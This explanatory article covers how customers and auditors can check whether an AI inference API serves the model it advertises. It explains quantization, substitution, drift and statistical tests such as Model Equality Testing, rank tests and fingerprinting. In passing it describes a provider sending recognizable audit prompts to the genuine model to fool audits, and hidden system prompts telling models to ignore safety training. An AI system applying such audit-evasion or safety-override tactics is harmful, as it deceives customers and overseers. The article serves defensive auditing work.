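# How to check that an AI inference provider serves the model it sells

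## What does a model API promise, and how can the promise be broken?

An AI inference provider runs a trained AI model on its own or rented hardware and sells access to it. (Inference means running a model, as opposed to training it.) Customers use the model through an application programming interface, or API. Their software sends the name of a model and some text over the internet, and the provider's servers send text back. Customers pay by the amount of text, at a price that depends on the model they name. They cannot see which model is running, and the text they get back is still fluent if the provider substitutes a cheaper model or sets something up wrongly by mistake.

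*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) calls this an information asymmetry, because the provider knows what is running while the customer sees only the answers. What a customer can learn from the answers depends on how a model produces them.

### How a model produces an answer

A language model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training sets the weights, and they don't change between requests. A name such as Llama-3.1-70B refers to one particular file, with about 70 billion weights. Some developers, such as Meta with Llama, publish the file, so anyone with enough hardware can run it. Others, such as Anthropic with Claude, keep it private.

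The model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the text so far it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The provider's software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the procedure for the next token. This drawing is sampling. The customer can usually adjust it with a setting called temperature, T. If z_i is the score of token i, its probability is

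p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Suppose that at temperature T = 1, the model gives "blue" a probability of 0.6, "grey" 0.3 and "clear" 0.1 after "The sky was". At T = 0.5 the probabilities become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and at T = 2 they become 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. As T approaches zero, the software picks "blue" every time.

At ordinary sampling temperatures, an unchanged model can give different answers to the same request, so one strange answer proves very little. An auditor has to collect many answers and compare how often each kind occurs.

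Some APIs also return logprobs, the logarithms of the probabilities of possible next tokens, which leaves the auditor with less counting to do. In the example these are −0.51, −1.20 and −2.30. Logprobs also vary slightly between identical requests to an unchanged model. Of the eleven services that Cai and colleagues listed in March 2025, four returned no logprobs: AWS Bedrock, Nebius AI, Mistral and Anthropic. OpenAI and the Chinese developer DeepSeek returned them for the 20 most likely tokens, and the rest returned them for between one and five.

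### Quantization

Providers can run the same model at different levels of numerical precision. Developers commonly release weights as 16-bit numbers. Quantization means storing the weights, or computing with them, in fewer bits. Eight bits can represent 256 values and four bits only 16, so each weight is rounded to the nearest available value. If those values are 0.05 apart, a weight of 0.137 becomes 0.15. This rounding slightly changes the probabilities that the model computes.

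The attraction is memory. A 16-bit number takes two bytes, so a model with 70 billion parameters needs

- 70 billion × 2 bytes = 140 gigabytes at 16 bits,
- 70 billion × 1 byte = 70 gigabytes at 8 bits,
- 70 billion × ½ byte = 35 gigabytes at 4 bits.

On graphics processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each, the 16-bit version needs two. The 8-bit version just fits on one, and the 4-bit version leaves more than half of it free for serving customers. (Real quantized files run somewhat larger, since they also hold scaling factors for blocks of weights.)

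Besides its weights, a model needs memory for the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for every token it has already processed. For Llama-3.1-70B, the cache holds about 164,000 numbers per token, or a third of a megabyte at 16 bits, so a conversation of 100,000 tokens takes up about 33 gigabytes. A provider can quantize this cache without quantizing the weights. It can then truthfully advertise "full-precision weights" while still computing with rounded numbers.

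Quantization is ordinary practice and often openly declared, but people treat the compressed model and the original as the same thing. In *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship*, an opinion piece on his own benchmarks of open-weight models, Ferrara (2026) argues that an evaluation holds only for the version tested. A developer may evaluate a model at full precision and then ship a version compressed several times over. Precision labels do not reliably show how much a model has been compressed. In the cases he examined, they understated the compression by a factor of three to 14. His figures concern model files, so they do not show how often commercial providers mislabel what they serve, but they suggest that a provider could pass on a misleading label in good faith.

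### From developer to customer

Some developers, such as DeepSeek and Anthropic, sell access to their own models. Customers usually get open-weight models through a longer chain, in which a developer publishes the weights and many unrelated providers host them, each with its own hardware, software and level of precision. There may also be a gateway between provider and customer, which passes requests to one or more providers under a single API. Unofficial resellers called shadow APIs offer closed models without documenting where they send the requests.

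The natural unit to audit is the endpoint, which is one model name offered at one address by one provider or gateway. The same name offered at five addresses makes five endpoints, and one can be faulty while the other four are fine.

A seller's promise about an endpoint is mostly a short list of specifications. For example, TechNode, a news site on Chinese technology, reported that DeepSeek's listing for the model name deepseek-v4-pro gave the current version as DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813, with a context length of 1 million tokens (the amount of text the model can take into account at once), a maximum output of 384,000 tokens, and a price per million tokens. A customer can check the price on the bill and the output limit with one long request, but the version is hard to check. Such specifications also leave room for argument because they don't cover the precision at which the provider computes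 or the instructions it adds to the customer's text.

Gateways make the promise even less specific. According to 商傳媒's *AI模型名實不符引關注 恐衝擊服務合約及法律證據* (2026), a Taiwanese news report that draws on the site MarkTechPost, the gateway OpenRouter offers quantized versions as an option that is on by default. The same report describes a router from the coding-tool company Cursor that picks a model for each request by context, complexity and subject, and that reportedly cut early testers' costs by 30% to 50%. If a small model answers an easy question, a customer who requested a different model by name has grounds to complain, but one who bought automatic routing does not.

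### The ways a service can depart from its label

The most obvious way to break the promise is substitution, which means serving a different model from the one named. Cai and colleagues list the obvious candidates: a smaller member of the same family (8 billion parameters in place of 70 billion), a model from another family (Mistral in place of Llama), a fine-tuned variant, or a quantized version of the right model. Quantization deserves separate treatment because the weights are still derived from the genuine ones and the outputs stay much closer to those of the genuine model.

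In partial substitution the provider serves the wrong model on only some of the requests. If it sends each request to the genuine model with probability p and to the substitute otherwise, the customer faces a mixture:

P_mixed(y|x) = p · P_spec(y|x) + (1 − p) · P_alt(y|x)

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, P_spec is the distribution of answers from the specified model, and P_alt is the distribution from the substitute. As p approaches 1, the mixture approaches P_spec, so the provider saves less and the substitution becomes harder to detect.

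A provider can also keep the named model but alter its behavior. It can fine-tune the model, which changes the weights through a short extra round of training. Or it can leave the weights unchanged and add a hidden system prompt, which puts the provider's own instructions before the customer's text. Either method can change the tone of the answers or what the model refuses to do, while leaving most of its knowledge and skill intact.

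A provider can break the promise in two further ways that show mainly on demanding work. It can shorten the context, for example by dropping the oldest part of a long document before the model reads it. Tests with short prompts would not reveal this. The provider can also reduce reasoning effort. Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and longer reasoning takes more computing. DeepSeek lets customers of its V4 models choose low, high or max effort, so a provider that quietly ran "low" for customers who had asked for "max" would be serving the right weights but giving them much less than they requested.

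Finally, drift is a change over time in what an endpoint serves under the same name. A provider may make such a change officially. DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026) records that the company moved the name deepseek-chat to a new version five times between March and December 2025, including two moves a week apart in September. On 17 October 2026, the company moved deepseek-flash to an updated model and told customers that the calling method and price had not changed. Most customers presumably welcome an upgrade, but a researcher halfway through an experiment may not, nor may an auditor whose reference (the trusted copy that stands for the genuine model) predates the change.

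### Disclosed and silent changes

Whether a change of model breaks a promise depends a good deal on what the provider tells the customer and when. Two cases from 2026, both confirmed on the companies' own pages, illustrate this.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers, separate AI systems that screen requests for sensitive subjects such as cybersecurity and biology. When a classifier flagged a request, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, answered instead. Anthropic disclosed this in the launch post, promised to inform users each time it happened, and said that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that app users see a notice and a label naming the model that wrote the answer. The newer Opus 5 has since become the fallback for biology.

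On the API, however, a flagged request by default returns a refusal with a reason. Customers who want a fallback must opt in, and Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* tells them to check the response's "model" field to see which model answered. This is about as complete as disclosure gets, but a dishonest provider could write any name in that field.

The substitution has measurable effects. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Fable 5 scored 84.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of coding tasks, and that 20.9% of the trials fell back to Opus 4.8 partway through. Mythos 5, which has the same weights without the additional safeguards, scored 88.0%, and Opus 4.8 alone scored 82.7%. Because the subject of the request triggers the switch, the p in the mixture formula varies with the subject. It is close to 1 for a question about cooking and close to 0 for one about building malware, so an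 auditor who asked only about cooking would probably never get an answer from Opus.

At first, Anthropic did not notify users when one of Fable 5's safeguards took effect. The original system card, as Willison (2026) quotes it, said that for requests about developing frontier language models, Anthropic would limit Fable's effectiveness rather than fall back to another model. It would use methods such as prompt modification, steering vectors (numbers added to the model's internal calculations to push its behavior in some direction) or fine-tuning a small set of weights, and these measures would "not be visible to the user". Anthropic estimated that they would affect roughly 0.03% of traffic, Fortune (2026) reported. Critics objected at once, and the company reversed the policy the day after the launch. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash,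 Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*. Flagged requests of this kind now visibly fall back to another model or return a reason for the refusal.

Anthropic had described the first version in a 319-page document, but no customer could know whether it had affected a particular answer. A customer who gets a bad answer needs that information.

DeepSeek planned to serve a different model under an existing model's name. When it released DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 10 September 2026, DeepSeek (2026) announced that from 14 September it would send all requests for the larger V4 Pro to V4.1 Flash, at Flash prices, until a V4.1 Pro was ready. The company said that several parties' tests put the new model ahead of V4 Pro on performance, cost and speed. By 11 September, IT之家's *DeepSeek将继续提供V4 Pro API调用服务* (2026) reported, DeepSeek had decided to keep V4 Pro running, and the change log attributes the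 decision to user demand. The switch never took place, although the announcement page still carried the old notice in late November.

A similar switch did take place one tier down. DeepSeek retired V4 Flash and now sends requests for deepseek-v4-flash to V4.1 Flash, which has a new architecture. DeepSeek recorded the switch in its change log, but a business that has used the same model name since the spring may not know that it is now using a different model from the one it tested.

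The planned V4 Pro switch also shows that a disclosed change and a fraud can be technically almost identical. At peak hours, DeepSeek charged 27 yuan per million output tokens for V4 Pro and 8 yuan for Flash. If it had rerouted V4 Pro requests to Flash without telling customers or lowering the price, they would have paid more than three times the Flash rate for Flash.

### Deceit and misconfiguration

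A provider can silently change what it serves without intending to cheat anyone. Cai and colleagues point out that a provider under heavy load may reroute requests to a less busy variant of the model. An engineer may also load the wrong file by mistake, leave a context limit in place after a test, or make an error in the chat template (the fixed markers that separate the user's words from the model's). Each of these mistakes can make a genuine model look like a worse one.

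A test can show that an endpoint's outputs differ from the genuine model's, but not whether the difference is deliberate, which only the provider's records and intentions can settle. The distinction matters a great deal to a regulator considering a fine, but hardly at all to a customer whose product has stopped working. Cai and colleagues describe one pattern that is hard to produce by accident, because someone has to build it. The provider recognizes likely audit questions, such as items from well-known benchmarks, sends them to the genuine model, and serves a cheaper one to everybody else.

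### The logic of a test

An audit starts from the assumption that the provider is honest and asks whether the data are compatible with it. Cai and colleagues write this null hypothesis as

H₀: P_actual(y|x) = P_spec(y|x) for all prompts x in the audit's range,

where P_actual is the distribution of answers that the endpoint really gives. The alternative, H₁, is that the two distributions differ for some prompt in that range. The auditor collects answers from the endpoint and from the reference, computes some measure of the difference between them, and rejects H₀ if the difference is larger than chance would plausibly produce.

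Such a test can flag an honest endpoint or miss a deviating one. Its false positive rate is the share of honest endpoints it flags, and its power is the share of deviating endpoints it catches. The auditor sets the false positive rate, often at 5%, by deciding how large a difference to tolerate. Power then depends on how much the models differ and how many answers the auditor collects.

Suppose an auditor repeatedly sends one prompt asking for a number from one to ten. The genuine model answers "7" 60% of the time, and a substitute does so 50% of the time. In 100 answers from an honest endpoint, the count of sevens will fall between 51 and 69 about 95% of the time, so the auditor flags any count outside that range. The substitute gives 50 sevens on average, so the test catches it only a little more than half the time. With 400 answers, the range is 221–259, which is narrower relative to the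 number of answers, and the test catches the substitute about 98% of the time. If the provider instead serves a quantized version that answers "7" 58% of the time, the 400-answer test catches it only about one time in eight. Small deviations take many more answers to detect, and passing a weak test is almost no evidence that they are absent.

H₀ also requires identical distributions, which is stricter than what most customers care about. With enough data, a test will reject H₀ over a difference no user would notice. An auditor therefore has to decide how large a deviation matters before deciding how many answers to buy.

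False positives add up when a regulator or a gateway tests many endpoints. If 10 of 200 endpoints deviate, a test with a 5% false positive rate and 80% power will flag, on average, eight of those 10 and nine or ten of the other 190, so more than half of the flagged endpoints will be false positives. A cheap test like this can be used for screening, but the flagged endpoints need a stronger, confirmatory test on fresh data before anyone names a provider in public. If the second test has a 1% false positive rate, it will clear nearly all of the nine or ten wrongly flagged endpoints.

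## Can the text of the answers show that the model is not the promised one?

Every endpoint returns text, so an auditor can run a text-only test on any of them without the provider's help. These tests are good at detecting a completely different model but much less reliable at detecting a quantized version of the promised one, though researchers disagree about how much less.

### Simple checks

The most obvious check is to ask the model its name. Cai and colleagues sent questions such as "Who developed you?" 500 times each to four open-weight models and to 8-bit versions of them. The answers gave a family and a developer, such as Gemma and Google DeepMind, but nothing more specific. Direct questions about size or quantization got a correct answer less than 5% of the time, and the other responses were often refusals or made-up numbers. A model's answer can draw only on its training and its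 system prompt, and quantization usually happens after training. The provider can also dictate the answer. When the researchers added the hidden instruction "You are LLaMA, an AI assistant developed by Meta AI", Gemma, Mistral and Qwen models generally gave the false identity, though some occasionally contradicted it.

A more serious attempt uses a classifier, a separate model that learns to recognize other models by their style. In earlier work by Sun and colleagues, classifiers correctly identified the source of a text about 98% of the time when the candidates were different models, and about 80% of the time when they were larger and smaller models from one series. Cai and colleagues trained the same kind of classifier on 10,000 answers from each version of four models to tell the original from 8-bit versions in two number formats, FP8 and INT8. Its accuracy ranged from 48.7% to 51.7%,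 about the same as random guessing.

An auditor could also run a standard benchmark and compare the score with the genuine model's. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, Llama-3-70B scored 78.17% and its FP8 version 77.84%. That gap is about twice the spread between repeated runs, so an auditor who ran the whole benchmark on both versions under identical conditions might just detect it. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the FP8 version of the 70B model scored higher than the original (33.2% against 29.6%), while the FP8 version of the 8B model scored five points lower than the original on a mathematics benchmark. A higher temperature can also lower a score, so a provider that does not disclose its temperature could blame a low score on that setting.

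The last simple check is to compare answers word for word. At temperature zero, where tokens are not drawn at random, two copies of a model should in theory write the same text. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to various API services and to their own copies of Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, and the outputs never matched exactly. They suspect the causes are small variations in the arithmetic of graphics processors and differences between the providers' software. If two tokens have almost the same score, a tiny rounding difference can change which one is picked, and all the text after it may then differ.

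Since honest copies of a model disagree too, an auditor needs to know how much they normally disagree.

### Model Equality Testing

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this into a statistical test. The auditor chooses some prompts and collects several answers to each, from the endpoint and from the reference, with the same settings. The next step is to measure how similar any two answers are, by going through them token by token and counting the positions at which they agree:

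k(y, y′) = Σ_i 1{y_i = y′_i}

The expression 1{…} equals 1 if the two tokens are the same and 0 if they are not. This measure is the Hamming kernel. (The related Hamming distance counts the positions at which two strings differ.) The auditor then computes the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

MMD(P, Q) = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(q, q′)] − 2 E[k(p, q)]

Here p and p′ are two answers from the reference, q and q′ are two from the endpoint, and E is the average over all such pairs of answers to the same prompt. If one model produced both samples, answers from different samples are as similar as answers from the same sample, and the MMD is close to zero. If a different model produced each sample, answers from different samples are usually less similar, and the MMD is higher.

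Suppose the only prompt is "Name three fruits", and the auditor has four answers from each side:

| Reference | Endpoint |
|---|---|
| apple banana orange | banana apple grape |
| apple banana grape | banana apple orange |
| apple banana orange | banana apple grape |
| apple pear orange | banana pear grape |

The four reference answers make six pairs, which agree at 12 positions in total, an average of 2 per pair. Pairs of endpoint answers also average 2. The 16 pairs of one reference answer and one endpoint answer agree at only 7 positions in total, an average of 0.44 per pair. The MMD is therefore 2 + 2 − 2 × 0.44, or about 3.1.

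The auditor can use a permutation test to check whether 3.1 is large. If both sides run the same model, shuffling the labels "reference" and "endpoint" should make no systematic difference. There are 70 ways to split the eight answers into two labeled groups of four. Only the real split and the same split with the labels swapped give an MMD as high as 3.1, and the next highest value is 2.0. The p-value is the share of splits that give an MMD at least as high as the real one, which is 2/70, or about 0.03. At a false positive rate of 5%, the auditor rejects the hypothesis that the endpoint serves the reference model.

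The result depends heavily on the choice of kernel. A stricter kernel could count only answers that match completely. In the example, each side has one such pair, and 14 of the 70 divisions keep both pairs intact, so the p-value is 0.20, too high to show that the models differ. Exact matches become rarer as answers get longer. With Llama-3's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, a small sample of 50-token answers may contain no exact duplicates.

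The Hamming kernel is sensitive, but it can miss differences in how tokens are combined because it compares only how often each token occurs at each position. Suppose one model answers "heads heads" or "tails tails" with equal probability, and another answers "heads tails" or "tails heads". Both produce "heads" half the time in each position, so their MMD is exactly zero, although they never give the same answer. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and argue that the kernel detects the changes providers are likely to make.

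Each simulated audit used 25 prompts, all fragments of Wikipedia articles in five languages, which the models continued for up to 50 tokens at temperature 1. The altered models were quantized to 4, 8 or 16 bits or carried a watermark, a statistical pattern that marks text as machine-written. With an average of ten answers per prompt, or 250 in all, the test had a median power of 77.4% at a false positive rate of 5%. It also detected a lightly fine-tuned Llama-3 8B more than half the time, even when the fine-tuning data were computer code and the test prompts were encyclopedia text.

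The test had little power to distinguish 16-bit versions from the 32-bit reference. This hardly matters in practice, since a provider that serves the usual 16-bit release is honest. When Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 commercial endpoints, they flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit version.

Real audits are also harder than these simulations because many APIs return plain text without marking where one token ends and the next begins, so the auditor has to compare characters instead. For an 8-bit version of Llama-3 8B, comparing characters cut the test's power from 79% to 30%. Collecting 50 answers per prompt instead of ten raised the power to 96%, and each audit would still have cost less than $5 at 2024 prices.

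When the test compared characters and used ten answers per prompt, it caught every swap between unrelated model families. When Llama-3.1 8B replaced Llama-3.1 70B, it detected the swap only 53% of the time. This swap would probably tempt a dishonest provider most, since the 8B model has about a ninth of the weights.

### Ranking answers with a local copy

Model Equality Testing repeats each prompt several times, which a provider could notice. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that sends each prompt only once and works with ordinary user questions. Most of the computation happens on the auditor's own computer, which must run a genuine copy of the model, so the method only works for open-weight models.

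For each prompt, the auditor gets one answer from the endpoint and 100 from the local copy, then uses the local copy to score all 101. At each position in an answer, the local copy ranks the possible next tokens from most to least likely, and the auditor notes the rank of the token that appears. The answer's score is the average natural logarithm of these ranks, so an answer full of unlikely tokens gets a high score. A token ranked first adds 0 to the sum being averaged, and a token ranked tenth adds 2.3. The researchers tried five ways of scoring, and this one separated models best.

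The auditor next works out where the endpoint's answer falls among the 100 local ones:

r = (number of local answers with a lower score + U × number with the same score) / 100

U is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If the endpoint serves the genuine model, its answer is one more draw from the same distribution, and r is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so its values over many prompts should be spread evenly. If a substitute picks unlikely tokens more often than the genuine model does, the values of r cluster near 1.

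A standard statistic, the Cramér–von Mises statistic, measures the unevenness. The auditor sorts the n values from smallest to largest and compares them with n evenly spaced points:

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ_i ((2i − 1)/(2n) − r_(i))²

Here r_(i) is the i-th smallest value. A large ω² leads to rejection.

Zhu and colleagues compared the rank test with the MMD test, using 100 API calls for each. They varied the share of requests that the substitute answered and averaged each test's power over the whole range, so a test that could not detect the substitute would score about 0.05. Against hidden system prompts that told the model to ignore its safety training, the rank test scored between 0.86 and 0.90 and the MMD test between 0.75 and 0.82. Against a 4-bit version of Gemma-2 9B, the rank test scored 0.39 and the MMD test 0.21. Neither test reliably detected the 8-bit versions of Gemma-2 9B and Mistral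 7B.

The rank test is also less sensitive to trivial differences in format. On one commercial endpoint for Mistral 7B, the MMD test rejected the endpoint every time and the rank test only 19% of the time. The endpoint dropped the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every later character by one position. After the researchers put the space back, the MMD test's rejection rate fell to 21%. They have not tried the rank test against a provider that knows exactly how the test works.

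### Prompts with two nearly tied answers

Near-ties between tokens spoil word-for-word comparison, but they can also help detect when an endpoint changes. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for this called B3IT. It looks for prompts on which two tokens are tied for most likely first token, called border inputs, and uses them to detect changes.

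This works because the temperature formula divides every score by T. Suppose two tokens have equal scores, so each appears half the time, and a small change to the model raises one score by 0.05. At T = 1, that token's probability rises from 50% to 51.2%, and an auditor would need roughly 12,500 answers to have an 80% chance of noticing. At T = 0.01, the same change raises the probability to 99.3%, and a handful of answers is enough. But if one token leads by a wide margin, the model picks it every time at low temperature, both before and after the change, so the auditor sees no difference. Chauvin and colleagues prove that as T approaches zero, the signal-to-noise ratio grows without limit for tied tokens and falls to zero otherwise.

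Exact ties are common in practice, though in theory they should almost never happen. The researchers attribute them to the limited precision of the numbers and to nondeterminism. To find them, the auditor sends many very short prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those that produce more than one first token. Of 131 commercial endpoints, 78% had at least one border input. The method could not work on two others because the API hid the model's reasoning, including the first token.

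The auditor then samples each border input 50 times to establish a baseline, and samples it again later. The simplest form of the test raises an alarm if one set of answers contains a token that the other lacks. If two tokens remain equally likely, the chance of a false alarm after n new answers is close to 2 × (1/2)^n, which is 25% for three answers and 0.2% for ten. To make three answers enough, the researchers average the differences in token frequencies across five border inputs.

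They tested this on nine small models, which they altered by fine-tuning, deleting some of the weights or adding noise. They measured accuracy as the probability that a changed model gets a higher alarm score than an unchanged one, so guessing gives 0.5. B3IT reached 0.9 with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices. The MMD test at temperature zero reached 0.61 for about the same money, and reaching 0.88 cost $67 a year.

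The comparison is a little unfair to Model Equality Testing, which can check whether an endpoint has served the wrong model since it opened. B3IT compares an endpoint only with its own past, so such an endpoint will pass every check. The benchmark also did not include quantization, so it doesn't show how well B3IT would catch a provider that switched to fewer bits.

### The disagreement over quantization

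Cai and colleagues ran the MMD test on quantized versions of smaller models and found a power below 20%, usually close to the 5% that chance alone would produce. They concluded that text-based methods struggle to detect quantization. Gao and colleagues had reported a median power of 77.4% for the same test. Much of the difference disappears once one looks at individual models. These are the results of Gao and colleagues for the token-by-token test with 250 answers:

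| Model | Power against 4-bit version | Power against 8-bit version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3 8B | 93% | 79% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 100% | 8% |
| OLMo 7B | 99% | 36% |
| Mistral 7B | 89% | 30% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 63% | 24% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 12% | 6% |

The test nearly always caught 4-bit versions, with Gemma the main exception, and usually missed 8-bit versions of small models. A power below 20% roughly fits this table for 8-bit versions of Llama-3.1 8B or Gemma, but not of Llama-3 8B.

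In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) trained a simple classifier on short runs of characters from the answers that Gao and colleagues had published. It separated the 4-bit and 8-bit versions of Llama-3 70B from the 16-bit one almost perfectly, with scores of 1.00 and 0.99, where guessing gives 0.5. For Llama-3 8B the scores were 0.53 and 0.45, no better than guessing. The quantized 8B versions still leave a trace in the text, but it is much harder to detect in a single answer than in 1,250. With 50 answers per prompt, the MMD test caught the 4-bit version every time and the 8-bit version 96% of the time, even when it compared characters.

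The results for the 70B models may overstate how well the test detects quantization. When the reference was Llama-3.1 70B, the character-based test caught its 8-bit version 99% of the time but caught a switch to the 8B model only 53% of the time. It would be strange if rounding the weights to 8 bits normally changed a model's text more than replacing it with a model a ninth of its size. The 4-bit versions of both 8B models scored zero on HumanEval, a set of programming tasks on which the full-precision Llama-3.1 8B scored 67%, and one of them produced gibberish such as a long row of exclamation marks. A sound 4-bit version should not fail this badly. Some of the quantized models in this data set were probably damaged in ways that a competent provider would avoid, and the reanalysis has the same problem because it uses the same answers. By contrast, the classifiers that Cai and colleagues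 trained on their own 8-bit versions of a 70B Llama model did no better than chance.

There is some independent evidence that a model's size affects how easily quantization can be detected from its answers. Zhang and colleagues asked small Qwen3 models for strings of 16 random bits and compared 4-bit with 16-bit versions. They set a threshold that about 5% of answers from the 16-bit versions would cross. The share of 4-bit answers that crossed it was 35% for the model with 0.6 billion parameters, 74% for the 1.7-billion model and 100% for the 4-billion model. Two separate runs of the 16-bit version of the smallest model stayed below the 5% level, so the method was not just detecting noise.

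Detection also depends heavily on the prompt. When the researchers instead asked the smallest model for a single number from a range of 100, and left out clues from the length of the answer, the difference disappeared. In one set of simulations with ordinary text, Gao and colleagues found that the test's power to detect an 8-bit version was 11% with English passages and 100% with French or Spanish ones. An auditor who can run both versions locally should therefore try prompts beforehand and keep the ones that distinguish them.

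For now, a customer who suspects that the provider is serving a 4-bit version has a good chance of confirming it from text, given the right prompts and a few hundred answers. For a small model, passing the test is almost no evidence that the provider isn't serving an 8-bit version. Nearly all of this evidence is from models with at most about 70 billion parameters, and many current open-weight models are far larger. Quantization should be easier to detect in those models if the trend with size continues, but the experiments above do not establish that.

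### What a rejection proves

If the auditor has the right reference and has set the false positive rate correctly, a rejection is good evidence that the endpoint behaves differently from the reference on the prompts tested. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) claim no more than this for their test in *Ventor-QTest*, which repeats fixed prompts and compares the counts of different answers with the reference's probabilities. They write that text alone cannot prove which component changed or whether anyone intended it, and that their scores do not identify a level of quantization. A rejection in *KBF* (2026), another black-box audit, likewise indicates "inconsistency with the reference endpoint under the tested conditions".

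The MMD test can reject a model with genuine weights because of innocent differences in setup. If the endpoint ignores the requested temperature and samples at 0.5 instead of 1, the test rejects practically every time. A different chat template can have a similar effect, and an auditor who doesn't check for it might blame the provider. Gao and colleagues found that the standard template for Llama-3.1 inserted the current date, which the APIs they tested apparently left out. They noticed because the prompt token counts reported by the APIs didn't match their own, and they changed their reference accordingly.

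Differences in hardware can also raise the false positive rate. Zhu and colleagues ran the same weights on two types of graphics processor and compared the outputs using tests set to a false positive rate of 5%. The actual rate was 6% to 9% for the rank test and 8% to 14% for the MMD test. A rate of 14% instead of 5% would put nearly three times as many honest providers under suspicion. The remedy is to measure the rate on genuine copies running on different hardware and software, instead of trusting the nominal figure.

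Cai and colleagues note that the MMD can be large even for a reputable provider such as Together AI. They infer that differences in inference software produce false results, so "such testing cannot be fully trusted". The general worry is fair, but this example is weak support for it. Together AI was one of two providers in the 2024 audit that disclosed changes affecting their outputs, in its case quantization, so the large MMD could have been a correct result. Nobody can tell a false alarm from a true one in such a case without access to the provider's servers.

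Even when two providers advertise the same model at the same precision, a difference in their outputs does not prove that either is serving something else. Zhang and colleagues compared two providers that both advertised Mistral Nemo at FP8, and could tell their outputs apart perfectly. They attribute this to differences in low-level arithmetic software. That is plausible, but they could not inspect the servers, so one of the providers might have been running something else.

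Finally, a rejection does not prove that the answers are worse. Gao and colleagues compared the MMD with differences in accuracy on HumanEval and found a moderate correlation (R² = 0.39), but some endpoints that differed from the reference scored higher than it did. Wu and colleagues measured the average deviation and the most extreme deviations of seven hosted versions of DeepSeek models. Neither measure was closely related to accuracy on GPQA Diamond. On Terminal-Bench, where a model has to carry out long series of steps on a computer, the success rate of endpoints with pronounced extreme deviations fell as the tasks gave the model more chances to go wrong. This pattern makes sense because one bad step can ruin a long task, but seven endpoints are too few to establish a rule.

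## Can an auditor tell which model is answering instead?

The tests described so far compare an endpoint with a single reference, so they can show only that the two differ. A customer who pays for GPT-5 would also want to know whether the difference comes from a hidden system prompt or a much smaller model. To find out, the auditor needs a library of known models. The auditor enrols each candidate by sending it a set of questions, called probes, and storing a summary of its answers, called a fingerprint. The auditor then sends the same probes to the suspect endpoint and looks for the fingerprint that best fits its answers.

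In principle, this approach handles innocent differences better. An endpoint with an unusual chat template may fail a test of equality and still be much closer to the genuine model than to any other model in the library. But this only works if the probes draw answers that differ a lot between models and stay much the same when one model runs with another system prompt or temperature.

### Crafted questions

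Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) searched for such probes by hand. They built their tool, LLMmap, for security testers who want to know which model an application runs on. They selected the eight prompts that worked best together from about 50 promising ones.

Some of the prompts ask the model about itself, and even a wrong answer can help identify it. For example, Phi-3-mini answered that it was GPT-4, while the larger Phi-3-medium models correctly named Phi. Other prompts are harmful requests, because the wording of a refusal differs between models and depends little on the system prompt. The pool also includes ethical questions with an obvious answer and sentences that mix several languages.

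Software converts each question and answer into lists of numbers, and a small neural network condenses all eight pairs into one signature of 384 numbers. The researchers trained the network to give similar signatures to answers from the same model under different settings, and dissimilar signatures to answers from different models. The auditor compares the suspect model's signature with a library of stored signatures and names the model with the nearest one. Adding a model to the library requires computing its signature, but not retraining the network.

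Pasquini and colleagues tested this on 42 models, using system prompts and settings kept out of the training data. The version that chose among the 42 names was right 95.3% of the time with eight queries and about 90% with three. The nearest-signature version was right 91% of the time, but only 81% for models that were left out of training and had their signatures added afterwards. The 81% figure is probably the most relevant to auditors, because developers keep releasing new models.

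Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested LLMmap on newer models in *Real Money, Fake Models*, a study of shadow APIs. They set up six endpoints. Three served GPT-5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-Reasoner under their own names. The other three used the same names but served GLM-4-9B (a small open-weight model), Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-Chat. LLMmap wrongly flagged the genuine models in 3% of runs and missed the substitutes in 5%. On the same endpoints, Model Equality Testing had a 4.7% false positive rate and missed 18.7% of the substitutions.

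These error rates are encouraging, but they come from repeated runs on only six endpoints, so they mostly measure the randomness of the answers. They are weak evidence of how well LLMmap would handle the many ways honest providers set up a model. The researchers also modeled the three substitutions on ones LLMmap had already reported in their market audit, so the test was unlikely to include any that LLMmap tends to miss.

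### Reasoning habits and random strings

The tool GateScope examines how a model works through a problem. Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, wrote 55 probes for it: 15 competition mathematics problems, 10 graduate-level science questions, 15 questions about events from 2021 to 2025, and 15 geographical puzzles. An example in their instructions asks for the highest geographic feature associated with the place where Starbucks began. The model must get from Starbucks to Seattle to Mount Rainier and return its steps and final answer in a fixed format.

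The software records features such as whether the answer is correct, how many steps the model wrote, how long they were, and whether it used mathematical notation. It ignores most of the wording. For each of 24 models, the researchers trained a classifier to decide whether an answer came from that model or one of the other 23. They had 12 answers from each model to each probe, and used ten for training and two for testing.

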